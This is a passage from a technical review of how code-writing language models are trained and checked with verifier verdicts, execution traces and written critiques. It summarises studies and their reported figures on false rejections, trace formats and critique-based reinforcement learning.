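A critique can also come after the verdict. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether short Python programs met their written requirements. They requested only a yes or no in one prompt, added an explanation in another, and added both an explanation and a corrected program in a third. The verdict always came first, so the written explanation could not have informed it. Any effect on the verdict had to come from the request itself or from reasoning the model did before answering.

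The reviewers rejected more correct programs when the prompt asked for an explanation and a fix as well as a verdict. GPT-4o's false rejection rate rose from 26% to 73% on HumanEval and from 36% to 88% on MBPP, another collection of short programming tasks. Averaged over all five models and three benchmarks, the rate rose from 41.9% to 60.7%, and a reward with that error rate would deny credit to most correct programs.

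Farrag repeated the study in November 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, after checking the benchmark. The MBPP tests contained assertions that the code never called, so every program that loaded had passed. The 533 pairs of correct and buggy programs covered only 91 tasks, so a mistake in one supposedly correct program could count against a reviewer several times. After removing programs with unreliable labels and adding Java translations of HumanEval, Farrag had 1,036 programs, 424 labelled correct and 612 labelled buggy.

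On these, asking for an explanation and a fix raised the false rejection rate from 10.6% to 16.0%. False acceptances were rare with either prompt, at 1.0% and 0.8%.

Some of the remaining "false" rejections were right. Farrag searched for inputs that would break the rejected programs and found defects in 79 programs that had passed the audit as correct. Many failed only at numeric limits, such as when a Java integer overflowed. With corrected labels, the false rejection rate was 3.7% for a verdict alone and 5.9% for a verdict with an explanation and a fix. These lower rates may be slightly too favourable because Farrag searched mainly among rejected programs, so defective programs that every reviewer accepted could still count as correct.

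Faulty labels explain only part of the difference between the two studies. When Farrag scored the new reviewers on the original programs with the original method, the prompt raised their false rejection rate from 14.9% to 20.3%, compared with 41.9% to 60.7% in Jin and Chen. Both used the same labels, so the remaining difference must come from the newer models or from changes in how they were run. The relative increase was similar, at a little under half in each study. The effect was smaller for stronger models, with an increase on the audited programs of 7.8 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5.

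If the corrected verdicts were used as rewards, the gap $J$ would be about 0.95 without explanations and 0.93 with them. This difference would hardly affect a policy's training, but it might matter to a developer because most submitted programs are correct. If 10 of 100 programs are buggy, reviewers using the longer prompt would reject about 9.9 buggy programs and 5.3 correct ones, so roughly a third of their rejections would be mistakes.

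### Testing a critique by running its fix

A critique that includes a proposed fix can be tested by running the fix. Jin and Chen ran the original program and the reviewer's fix on the benchmark's tests and on extra inputs generated by GPT-4o. They overturned the reviewer's rejection if both programs passed and behaved identically, or if only the original passed. This reduced the average false rejection rate from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. False acceptance rose slightly in some cases.

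In Farrag's replication, the same procedure overturned 62 of 195 rejections of supposedly correct Python programs. The rejections it kept were often justified. In 64 cases, the program and the fix gave different outputs on an input that the requirement allowed. The requirement supported the fix in 57 of these cases and the original program in only 2. Comparing the two programs therefore exposed errors in the benchmark.

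A proposed fix can also break a correct program. Of the fixes proposed for programs that still counted as correct after the labels were revised, 29% failed the tests or did not run.

Showing reviewers the results of the requirement's own examples reduced false rejections by 1.5 points with the original labels but only 0.4 points with the corrected labels, which is too small to distinguish from no effect. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected slightly more correct programs when it saw these results.

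A reviewer can run the wrong program. Farrag gave 300 HumanEval programs to OpenAI's Codex agent, running on GPT-6.2 Astra, and allowed it to execute code. The agent ran commands in 171 reviews, but in 168 it replaced the submitted program with its own fix and ran only the fix. These runs could show that the fix worked, but not that the original was broken. The agent accepted no buggy programs and rejected 18% of the correct ones.

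### Whether the critique names the real defect

A verifier can reject an incorrect program for the wrong reason. The reward is the same as it would be for the right reason, but the critique is useless or harmful to anyone trying to repair the program.

Jin and Chen compared explanations of correctly rejected programs with the benchmark's description of each bug. The explanations nearly always gave the right symptom, such as an incorrect output, but matched the type of bug only 38% to 75% of the time. In Farrag's study, 99.5% of explanations identified the planted bug. Part of this difference arises because Farrag asked only whether the explanation identified the changed code. In one of Jin and Chen's examples, the loop in a digit-counting function stops when the remaining number is 12 instead of 0. The reviewer pointed to that condition and explained the consequences, but called the problem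 missing logic, while the benchmark classified it as a wrong value. Jin and Chen counted this as a mismatch, although a programmer could have fixed the bug from the explanation.

Language models made the judgements in both studies. Farrag's judges correctly rejected all 30 control explanations that blamed an unchanged line of the same program, which makes the high figure more credible, but that figure applies only to short functions with a planted bug.

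Reviewers do less well on mistakes that coding agents make themselves than on planted bugs. For *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) collected 90 agent-written patches for Django that had passed the official SWE-bench tests. They classed 55 as wrong, using stricter tests and a later check of the labels. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 reviewed every patch at three levels of effort and could run code. The models accepted between 45% and 78% of the wrong patches, depending on the model and the effort, whereas Farrag's reviewers accepted about 1% of programs with planted bugs.

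The nine combinations of model and effort produced 205 rejections of wrong patches. The judge named the defect that made the patch wrong in 146 of these, named part of it in 23, and named something else in 36. The problems named in those 36 may also have been real, because a patch can have more than one defect. Higher effort mainly added rejections for the right reason. Opus both rejected the patch and named the defect for 22% of the wrong patches at low effort and 40% at high effort.

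The reviewers also accepted wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews their written feedback named the defect. Saunders and colleagues studied the reverse problem, in which a model detects a flaw but does not state it. Training on only the verdicts would reward the policy for defects that the reviewers had described.

Treating every criticism as grounds for rejection might not be an improvement, because the reviewers may have raised similar concerns about correct patches they accepted. Shen and colleagues did not count how often this happened. When the reviewers rejected correct patches, the problem they described was usually real. Of 27 such rejections, 18 described a real defect that the official fix also had, 5 described a real defect outside the scope of the issue, and 1 described a defect that did not occur.

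Many of these disagreements were about what the patch was supposed to do. A model reviewed the 55 wrong patches and judged that in 32 cases the issue did not require the behaviour checked by the failing test. Nobody checked these judgments by hand, but if they are right, some of the reviewers who named a defect and accepted the patch were following the issue as written.

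## Execution traces given back to the model that writes the code

When a program fails its tests, the policy can read the execution trace before it tries again. Some experiments write the trace into the program as comments. Suppose a function should return the length of the longest run of equal numbers in a list, but for the list 5, 5, 2, 2, 2 it returns 2 instead of 3:

```python
def longest_run(xs):                # xs = [5, 5, 2, 2, 2]
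    best = 0                        # best = 0
    run = 1                         # run = 1
    for i in range(1, len(xs)):     # i = 1, 2, 3, 4
        if xs[i] == xs[i - 1]:
            run += 1                # run = 2, 2, 3
        else:
            best = max(best, run)   # best = 2
            run = 1                 # run = 1
    return best                     # returned 2
```

The comments show that `run` reached 3 while `best` stayed at 2. The function updates `best` only when a different number ends a run, so it never checks the last run, which no number follows. Comparing `run` with `best` once more before the return statement would fix this.

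*NExT* (Ni, Allamanis and colleagues, 2024) introduced a trace format that numbers values in the order they occurred, shows only variables that changed, and leaves out the middle of long loops. With this format, about 95% of the examples in the paper's main benchmark fitted into a 2,000-token prompt, compared with 60% for an older format that lists every executed line.

### Repairs with a trace in the prompt

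Adnan and Kuhn tested whether traces help models fix programs they had failed to fix using error messages alone. They used four Qwen2.5 models from 2024, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote a program and had up to five chances to correct it after seeing the error message. Depending on the benchmark, between 79% and 100% of the remaining failures were failed assertions.

Adnan and Kuhn then restarted each of these unsolved tasks, allowing up to six calls to the model. In the control condition, the model wrote six separate programs without feedback. In the other two conditions, it wrote one new program and repaired it up to five times, using a trace of the first failing test in one condition and of every failing test in the other. The table shows how many tasks the models solved. BigCodeBench tasks use a wide range of Python libraries, and LiveCodeBench tasks are competitive programming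 problems.

| Benchmark | Unsolved tasks | Six fresh programs | Repair with one trace | Repair with all traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 1,014 | 227 | 299 | 261 |
| HumanEval | 40 | 20 | 21 | 18 |
| LiveCodeBench | 449 | 29 | 22 | 20 |

These are totals for the four models, so a task all four had failed counts four times. The abstract gives the repair rate with one trace on BigCodeBench as 26.7%, but 299 of 1,014 is 29.5%. The counts for the individual models add up to 299, so the count is more reliable than the percentage.

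Some of those 299 solutions did not use a trace, because the model wrote the first program in each new start before there was anything to trace. That first program solved about 96 tasks, so the traced repairs solved about 200 more, while the last five fresh programs solved about 130 more.

Even this comparison doesn't isolate the trace's effect. The repair prompts also included the failing input, the expected output and the actual output, and an error message with the same details might have been enough for some tasks. To find out, Adnan and Kuhn would have needed to rerun the ordinary repair loop from a new first program, which they did not do. They also ran each condition only once.

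On BigCodeBench, models that saw a trace resubmitted an identical program in 8% of attempts, compared with 28% in the original repair runs. Part of that difference probably comes from how the tasks were chosen, since the original runs include only tasks on which five repairs in a row had failed.

The advantage over fresh sampling on BigCodeBench grew with model size, mainly because fresh sampling fell from 26% for the smallest model to 16% for the largest. The repair rate with one trace stayed between 27% and 33%. The larger models had failed fewer tasks, and those were harder. Adnan and Kuhn add that a capable model tends to write the same wrong program again when it gets no feedback. The growth would otherwise be surprising, because larger models are better at simulating programs and should need a trace less if it mainly spares them that work.

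On LiveCodeBench, writing new programs solved slightly more tasks than repairing failed ones with traces, though the difference could be due to chance. Some of the tests are hidden, and when a program fails one, the model is told only that it failed, so there is no input to trace. But traces made little difference on the public tests either. With one trace, the models passed all the public tests on 28.5% of the unsolved tasks, compared with 27.8% in the original repair runs.

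Adnan and Kuhn suggest that programs for competition problems more often fail because the model chose the wrong algorithm or misread a constraint, in which case there may be no single faulty line for a trace to show. They did not classify the failures to check this.

### Other tests of traces in prompts

In *Towards Effectively Leveraging Execution Traces for Program Repair with Code LLMs*, Haque, Babkin and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of the trace more cleanly. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a faulty program and a failing test, with or without the execution trace. The programs came from three collections, giving six combinations of model and collection.

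Adding the trace raised the share of correct fixes in two of the six cases, both with GPT-4. It rose from 49.3% to 51.1% on Java programs with inserted bugs, and from 52.9% to 55.8% on a collection of submissions to programming problems. On students' Python programs, the trace lowered GPT-4's share from 79.1% to 73.7%. On the programming submissions, GPT-4's share reached 60.2% when the prompt left out the trace and asked it to work through the program's execution itself.

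The traces contained information that GPT-4 could not easily work out. When Haque and colleagues asked it to predict traces, it got half of them exactly right for correct student programs, 26% for faulty ones and 15% for a more varied collection. GPT-4 apparently could not use much of this information in the form it received.

Shorter traces may be easier to use. In two of the three collections, failed fixes had longer traces than successful ones, although programs with long traces may simply be harder to repair. Haque and colleagues also had GPT-4 condense each trace before the repair. The condensed traces did better than the failing test alone in four of the six combinations. Some of that gain may come from GPT-4 diagnosing the fault as it condensed the trace, especially when the weaker GPT-3.5 made the repair.

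In this study, putting the trace in inline comments led to fewer correct fixes on both Python datasets than listing it separately from the program. Haque and colleagues suggest that models rarely see such comments in training, and that long comments inside a loop separate it further from the rest of the program.

*Do Code Semantics Help?*, by Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), covers more formats and models. It compares five ways of writing a trace, including inline comments and a description in ordinary English. In one experiment, seven models wrote solutions to easy LiveCodeBench problems, and the traces either guided revisions or helped a judge choose among candidates. The trace did not improve the result in 36 of 56 comparisons. The exception was a concise format that lists only the variables that changed. It did at least as well as no trace in 11 of 14 comparisons.

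That experiment had little power to detect a benefit. The models' single-attempt scores are all multiples of 1/26, which suggests a test set of 26 problems, so one problem changes a score by almost four percentage points. Ties also count as failures to improve, including four cases in which DeepSeek-V3 solved every problem with and without a trace.

In the other experiment, Wang, Xie and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on examples of program repair, with or without traces, and concluded that traces have little value for fine-tuning. The results for repair support this conclusion, since adding a trace improved the score in only 4 of 15 comparisons, and by no more than 1.3 points.

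Their results for writing new programs are harder to interpret. They report that a model trained without traces did best in seven of nine cases, but in five of those seven the best model was the original, with no fine-tuning, and in the other two it had not been trained on repair examples. Models trained with traces scored higher than models trained on the same repair examples without traces in 31 of 45 cases. But fine-tuning made two of the three models much worse at LiveCodeBench, so the traces may only have reduced that loss.

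### Training a model to read traces

A model may need practice before it can use a trace well. When Ni and colleagues prompted the language model PaLM 2-L to explain a bug from a trace, it sometimes described errors that the trace did not contain. They then trained it on its own successful repairs:

1. The model reads a faulty program with its trace, then writes an explanation and a corrected program.
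2. The tests run on the corrected program, and only explanations that led to a working program are kept.
3. The original model is fine-tuned on these examples, and the process repeats with the new model.

After up to ten rounds, the model repaired 49.3% of faulty MBPP programs in one attempt, up from 23.2%. A model trained the same way without traces reached 44.1%, so most of the 26-point gain came from the training procedure and about 5 points came from the traces.

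Training with traces helped only when the model also had them at test time, and did not make it better at working out what a program does without them. When Ni and colleagues removed the traces at test time, its score fell to 40.8%, below the 44.1% of the model that had never been given any.

### Rewards for predicting what a program does

Traces can also be used to check a policy's predictions about part of a program's execution. Software compares each prediction with the actual trace. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) describes Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on traces of more than 120 million functions. More recent methods use reinforcement learning to reward correct predictions about execution.

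*CODERL+* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds questions about program execution to ordinary RLVR. The policy writes programs as usual and gets a reward for those that pass every test. Later training batches reuse the failed programs as questions, in which the policy is given a program and an input and must predict the last value assigned to each variable. Its reward is the share of values it gets right. These questions make up about 40% of each batch.

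For the `longest_run` program above, the correct answers are the original list for `xs`, 4 for `i`, 3 for `run` and 2 for `best`. A policy that assumes the program works would give 3 for `best` and receive a reward of 0.75. The question is only about what the program does, so the policy can learn from it even if it can't solve the original problem.

This approach addresses a weakness that remains after ordinary RLVR, which Jiang and colleagues found improved a model's ability to infer these values by only 4%. It also helps when every attempt at a problem fails and the tests give no training signal, because the failed programs still provide questions whose answers differ in quality.

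Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ExecVerify*, separate the two kinds of training. A first stage teaches the policy to follow small synthetic programs, and a second trains it to write programs, with the share of tests passed as the reward. The first-stage questions concern individual steps. In `longest_run`, one might ask which line runs after `run = 1` in the `else` branch, or what value and type `run` has at that point. With the weights that Tang and colleagues chose, the reward is

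$$R = R_{\text{output}} + R_{\text{steps}},$$

where $R_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the policy predicts the program's final output and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{steps}}$ is the share of up to ten step questions that it answers correctly.

The policy learned mainly what the reward covered. When the reward counted only questions about the next line, the policy became better at predicting the path through a program and worse at predicting variables. When the reward counted only questions about variables, the policy's accuracy on paths fell from 73.0% to 54.6%. Tang and colleagues did not report how either reward affected the policy's ability to write programs.

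In *StepCodeReasoner* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model first inserts print statements at important points, such as after a loop or before a return. It puts none inside loops, to keep the traces short. The policy then reasons through the program and writes what each statement would print. An interpreter supplies the correct values.

Wang, Li and colleagues give each prediction its own advantage:

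$$A_i = A_i^{\text{group}} + 0.3\, r_i\,(1 + f_i).$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 if prediction $i$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and $f_i$ is the share of later predictions in the same answer that are correct. The first term compares the prediction with other attempts at the same print statement, as GRPO does for whole answers. The second term is a bonus for a correct prediction, which rises with $f_i$ from 0.3 to 0.6. Unlike in ordinary GRPO, a correct prediction gets a positive advantage even when every attempt in the group is correct.

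Rewarding each step made the reasoning more accurate. A policy rewarded only for the final answer got 84.5% of answers right but only 66.3% of the intermediate values. With a reward for each step, the figures were 91.6% and 80.7%. Many of the first policy's correct answers therefore came from faulty reasoning, which a reward for the final answer alone can't detect.

*Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) uses a similar method. It first fine-tunes a model on execution traces described in ordinary language, then uses reinforcement learning to train it on a mix of competitive programming and predicting a program's output, with a reward of +1 or −1.

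### Moving the penalty to the first wrong step

A trace can also help locate the part of a failed program that should be penalized, whereas ordinary GRPO spreads the penalty over every token. In *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation*, Kumar, Kumar and Gupta (2026) run the failed program and a known correct solution on the same input and look for the first point where the two programs' variables differ.

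In their example, a function should find the length of the longest strictly increasing subsequence of a list, but it compares numbers with `>=` instead of `>`, so it returns 4 instead of 3 for the list 1, 3, 3, 5. The two runs first differ when the function compares the second 3 with the first, so the penalty applies to the code that makes this comparison.

If the program's advantage is $A$ and the code at the point of divergence has $k$ tokens, each of those tokens gets $A/k$ and all others get zero. For example, if a 400-token program has an advantage of −0.5, spreading the penalty evenly gives each token −0.00125. If the code at the point of divergence has ten tokens, each of them gets −0.05 instead, a penalty 40 times as strong.

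The method needs a correct solution to every training problem, and that solution must be similar enough to the policy's program for their traces to be compared. Another language model reads both traces to find where they diverge. It also extracts requirements from the correct solution, such as which data structures a program may use. A program that passes every test but breaks one of these requirements is falsely rejected and gets no reward. Kumar and colleagues report that correct programs with a very different structure appeared to be rare in their data.

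The formula can also reinforce errors, which they don't discuss. The reward is the share of tests passed, so a faulty program that passes more tests than its group's average has a positive advantage. If the method places all of that advantage on the code where the program first goes wrong, training makes the error more likely. A simple remedy would be to concentrate only negative advantages there and spread positive ones over the whole program.

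### How large the gains are

The table compares the four reward methods on writing programs. Each score is the average percentage of problems solved in one attempt, and gains are in percentage points. The benchmarks differ between rows, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Method | Policy | Before training | Comparison | With traces | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 57.8 | 60.9 (ordinary RLVR) | 63.7 | 2.8 |
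| Tang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 51.0 | 54.9 (same stages, but no step questions) | 57.1 | 2.2 |
| Wang, Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 63.4 | 62.6 (earlier model rewarded for final answers) | 64.8 | 2.2 |
| Kumar and colleagues | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 72.0 | 73.2 (ordinary RLVR) | 75.5 | 2.3 |

Some published figures look larger because they are relative. Jiang and colleagues report an improvement of 4.6%, which is the gain of 2.8 points divided by 60.9. Tang and colleagues report a gain of up to 5.9% over strong baselines and elsewhere call it 5.9 points over ordinary RLVR. None of their benchmarks shows a 5.9-point gap between their model and the one trained with ordinary RLVR, but their model's average is 57.1 compared with 53.9, a relative gain of 5.9%.

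The comparison in Tang and colleagues' row is the most informative of the four because both policies went through the same stages and only one had to answer questions about individual steps. Jiang and colleagues also tested a version with questions only about inputs and outputs, which did worse than the full method on every type of task.

Jiang and colleagues found larger gains with other models, including 11.2 points with Llama-3.1-8B. Ordinary RLVR had left that model's average unchanged at 30.9, so part of the gain may come from stabilising a training run that was going badly.

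The evidence from Wang, Li and colleagues is the weakest on this question. Their policy beat the earlier model by 2.2 points at writing programs, but it beat the untrained model by only 1.4, because the earlier model had become slightly worse than the untrained one. They compared step rewards with a final-answer reward only on predicting execution. Still, their policy never practised writing programs during this training, so any improvement suggests that some of what it learned carried over.

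Kumar and colleagues tested whether it matters where the penalty falls. On HumanEval, the policy solved 82.1% of problems when the penalty fell on the first divergence, 80.2% when it fell on the last, 79.6% when it fell on a random part of the code that had run, and 79.0% when it was spread evenly. The theory predicts this order, but the whole range is only about five of HumanEval's 164 problems. On MBPP, penalizing the first divergence gave 68.9%, and the other three placements gave between 67.1% and 67.5%.

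The result also depended on how well the other model located the divergence. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model did this, the policy scored 78.9% on HumanEval and 66.1% on MBPP, no better than with ordinary RLVR. The smaller model scored 70.7% on HumanEval. Kumar and colleagues take the gap as evidence that the policy wasn't just copying the smaller model's knowledge, but the policy had already scored 78.6% before any training.

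### Why rewards may work where prompts do not

Putting traces in prompts has given mixed results, whereas gains have been reported for all four reward methods. One explanation is that a model repairing a program from a trace has to find the wrong value among many right ones, which requires knowing what each value should have been. A prediction reward instead turns the trace into questions with one correct answer each, and ordinary software checks the answers. The model never has to read a trace, and it can still use what it learns when it writes new programs.

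Kumar and colleagues' method only partly fits this explanation. The model has to read traces, but it can compare them with a correct run, so it doesn't need to work out the right values itself.

There is some evidence that prediction rewards change how a model represents execution. Jiang and colleagues trained simple linear models to estimate the values of variables from the policy's internal activations while it wrote programs. The estimates were more accurate after training with prediction rewards than after ordinary RLVR.

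Other evidence suggests that the lesson may not carry over fully. On CRUXEval, a test of predicting a program's inputs and outputs, the policy trained by Wang, Li and colleagues averaged 91.1% when it wrote down the intermediate values and 84.8% when it had to answer directly. The second score is slightly below the earlier model's 86.0%, so much of the policy's advantage came from working through the steps at test time, which a model doesn't normally do for every line it writes.

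The contrast between prompts and rewards may also be smaller than it looks. On all of BigCodeBench, including tasks that the models solved without help, Adnan and Kuhn got 78.4% with a single trace and 76.8% with fresh sampling. That 1.6-point gap is not far below the gains from rewards. The reward researchers each tested their own method, while Wang, Xie and colleagues mostly compared formats designed by other researchers. None of the four reward studies tested program writing with a policy of more than 8 billion parameters, so the gains may not hold for current models, which are far more capable.

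A direct test would start with one model and one set of traces. Some copies would train with prediction rewards and others with ordinary RLVR, using the same amount of computation. Each copy would then repair programs with and without a trace in the prompt. If the explanation is right, the copies trained with prediction rewards should do better even without a trace. If they do better only with a trace, the training has mainly taught them to read traces, as in Ni and colleagues' experiment.

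A second comparison would separate the effect of the trace's content from the effect of how it is used. One copy of the model would learn to imitate written traces, as in the fine-tuning experiments of Wang, Xie and colleagues, and another would be rewarded for correctly answering questions about the same traces. A third would be rewarded for correctly answering equally difficult questions unrelated to execution, such as where a variable's name appears in the program. If the third copy improved as much as the second, the gains would come from practice with checkable questions about code rather than from the traces.

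## Critiques and error messages as training signals

An error message or a critique describes a fault in words, which can save the policy from having to find it in a trace. But after training, the policy has to write its first attempt at a new problem without any feedback on it. Feedback in training is therefore most valuable if it improves what the policy later writes without feedback.

### Scoring an attempt again after reading the feedback

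The method of Hübotter and colleagues, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), uses the policy as its own teacher:

1. The policy writes several attempts at a problem $x$.
2. The tests run and return feedback $f$, such as an error message. If another attempt in the group passed, the feedback also includes that program.
3. The same model reads the problem and the feedback, then goes through the original attempt $y$ and calculates new probabilities for each next token.
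4. Training moves the policy's probabilities without the feedback towards the ones it gave with the feedback.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t \text{KL}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \text{sg}[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})]\bigr),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the attempt up to token $t$ and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The symbol sg means that training treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed. Otherwise, training could also reduce the loss by making the teacher ignore the feedback. Minimising this loss is equivalent to giving each possible next token $v$ its own advantage:

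$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

In one of their examples, a model is asked for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n and writes `range(1, n + 1)`. The feedback is "Don't include n." Suppose the policy gave the plus sign a probability of 0.9 and a closing bracket 0.1 after `range(1, n`, and the feedback changes these to 0.2 and 0.8. The plus sign then has an advantage of $\ln(0.2/0.9) = -1.50$ and the bracket $\ln(0.8/0.1) = +2.08$. Training makes the bracket more likely even though the policy didn't write it there. Tokens whose probabilities the feedback doesn't change, such as `def`, have an advantage of zero.

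The example also shows how heavily SDPO relies on the feedback. The original function arguably satisfied the request, since "from 1 to n" normally includes n, but the update would still train the policy to leave n out, and the loss contains no reward that could counteract this. Real tests determine which error message the teacher receives and which programs it is given as correct solutions, but the score for each token comes from the model's own interpretation of that feedback. A misleading message, or a misreading of an accurate one, therefore directly affects the update.

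On 131 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. It reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. Training and evaluation apparently used the same problems, with half of the evaluation tests available during training. The comparison with GRPO is still fair, but it doesn't show how either policy would do on new problems. On science questions and tool use, where the test questions were held out, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. Those experiments had no error messages, so the only feedback was the policy's own correct attempts.

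Error messages alone seem to have contributed less than the headline result suggests. After 60 training steps, the policy solved 39.9% of the programming problems when the feedback contained only the program's output and errors, 42.6% when it contained only a correct attempt, and 48.3% with both. Output and errors alone did no better than GRPO, which solved 41.2%, though it took 80 steps. Adding the failed attempt to the teacher's prompt lowered the solve rate from 48.3% to 44.5%, because the teacher then tended to agree with that attempt.

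Error messages matter more when there is no correct attempt to learn from. Hübotter and colleagues also ran SDPO on single problems, updating the policy after each batch of attempts until it found a solution. On nine very hard problems, SDPO succeeded within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for independent sampling and 35.6% for a conversation that kept the feedback in the prompt. They included only problems that at least one method solved, which raises all three figures.

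SDPO needs a model that can make good use of feedback. It was only slightly better than GRPO with Qwen3-0.6B, and worse with Qwen2.5-1.5B. A weighted average of the SDPO and GRPO advantages, with 90% of the weight on GRPO's, worked better than SDPO alone for Qwen3-0.6B but slightly worse for Qwen3-8B. The real reward seems to be a useful safeguard when the policy is a poor teacher.

### Learning from a revised answer

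Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, have the policy write a new answer instead of scoring the old one again. The policy gives a first answer $y_0$, another model criticises it, and the policy writes a revision $y_1$. Training then adjusts the probability of writing the revision from the original question $x$ alone, in the direction

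$$\bigl(R(y_1) - \text{mean}\,R(y_0)\bigr)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x),$$

where $R$ is the reward and the mean is over the group's first answers.

A revision's advantage depends on which average its reward is compared with. Suppose two of eight first answers are correct and all eight revisions are correct. GRPO would normally compare the revisions with each other, so every advantage would be zero even though the critiques had worked as well as possible. Compared with the first answers, whose average reward is 0.25, each revision has an advantage of +0.75.

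On puzzles and mathematics, a wrong critique does limited damage because the reward comes from checking the revision. If the critique leads to a wrong revision, that revision gets an advantage of −0.25 in this example, or zero if every first answer was also wrong. The creative writing tasks lack this protection because a language model supplies the reward.

Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with critiques from the much larger Qwen3-235B. On logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth, Llama's first answers were correct 80.2% of the time, compared with 37.3% after ordinary GRPO. The gain was much smaller on MATH500, a set of math problems (54.8% versus 52.6%). Some of the improvement may come from knowledge passed on by the larger model. Replacing the critiques with a statement that the answer was correct or incorrect gave worse results, so their content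 also mattered.

Simply letting the policy read critiques between attempts, and rewarding both attempts, was less reliable. First-answer accuracy was no better than with ordinary GRPO on two of the three kinds of puzzle, but it rose from 12.5% to 95.0% on the third.

Song and colleagues also trained the policy to predict the critique of its first answer, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts. This did even better, scoring 88.0% on the liar puzzles and 56.7% on MATH500. But nothing checks the critiques, so the policy also learns to reproduce the critic's mistakes.

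### Adding revisions to a failed group

*Critique-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) uses revisions only when every attempt at a problem has failed. The policy revises its attempts using critiques of them, and some of the revisions are added to the original group, with priority given to correct ones. If one correct revision joins seven failed attempts, it has an advantage of +7/8 and the others have −1/8. Under ordinary GRPO, the policy would have learned nothing from the problem. Training also gives extra weight to tokens in the revision that the policy would have been unlikely to write without the critique.

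Detailed critiques made a correct revision much more likely. Zhang and colleagues retested a policy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on problems it had failed in all four attempts. It solved 55% of the problems for which it received a step-by-step critique, but only 7% when told just that its solution was wrong. Adding the correct final answer did not help.

The difference was smaller after training. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 42.7% across eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge with the stronger of two GRPO baselines, and 47.1% with step-by-step critiques from GPT-4o. It averaged 44.6% when every critique was the sentence "The generated solution is incorrect", which adds no information to the reward. So 1.9 points of the 4.4-point gain came without any explanation of the error.

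More than four-fifths of the 4.4-point average gain comes from two mathematics competitions that, judging by their scores, have only about 70 problems in total. A critic stronger than the model being trained may not be necessary. Qwen3-8B reached 68.1% when it critiqued its own work and 68.3% when GPT-4o was the critic, compared with 63.8% for GRPO.

In the version with one-sentence critiques, the reward comes from comparing the answer with the known one, so the update has a check independent of the critic. With step-by-step critiques, the critic's verdict also sets the reward, so an incorrect critic could steer the revision towards a wrong answer and then approve it. When Zhang and colleagues deliberately swapped "correct" and "incorrect" in the critiques, the policy's output became increasingly random and its performance fell.

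### Training a critic on the revisions it produces

Another approach leaves the policy unchanged and trains the critic. In Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, a method called CTRL rewards the critic when its critique leads to a program that passes the tests. It has two stages:

1. A model writes critiques with access to the results of running each program. The critic then learns to imitate these critiques without seeing the results.
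2. The critic writes several critiques of the same program. A fixed model, the generator, revises the program once for each critique, and the tests run on every revision. GRPO then makes the critiques that led to passing programs more likely.

The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B as the generator. All figures are percentages of the whole set.

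| Feedback used for one revision | Solved | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 7.9 | – | – |
| Test output | 9.0 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Critique by the untrained model | 8.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Critique by the untrained model, which saw the test output | 11.8 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Critique after stage 1 | 8.4 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Critique after stage 2 | 11.8 | 4.7 | 0.9 |

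A critique based on the test output was more useful than the output itself, presumably because the critic had already worked out what the output meant. After both training stages, the critic did equally well without running any code. Five rounds of critique and revision raised the share of problems solved to 16.2%.

The critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger generator, though less consistently. One critique from the trained critic raised GPT-4o's score on CodeContests from 20.6% to 23.0%, while GPT-4o's own critiques raised it only to 21.0%. On LiveCodeBench, however, GPT-4o scored higher with critiques from the untrained Qwen model (35.4%) than with those from the trained critic (33.4%).

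Here the tests check the revised program, not the claims in the critique. If a wrong critique leads to a failing program, training makes that critique less likely. But the critic is rewarded for a wrong critique if the generator fixes the program anyway, and gets nothing for an accurate critique that the generator can't use. Since the generator is frozen, these misplaced rewards affect only the critic.

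### Why successful revisions are not enough

CTRL's second stage made critiques more useful but hardly improved the critic's ability to tell correct programs from wrong ones. The critic's macro-F1 rose from 61.2 to 68.6 in the first stage, which used real test results, and then only to 69.1 in the second.

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness on mathematical problems. When the reward was the correctness of the revised answer, the critic became too cautious and left many wrong answers unchanged. They then tried a reward of 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.2 for keeping a correct one, and 0 for any wrong final answer. This critic corrected more mistakes but also turned more correct answers into wrong ones.

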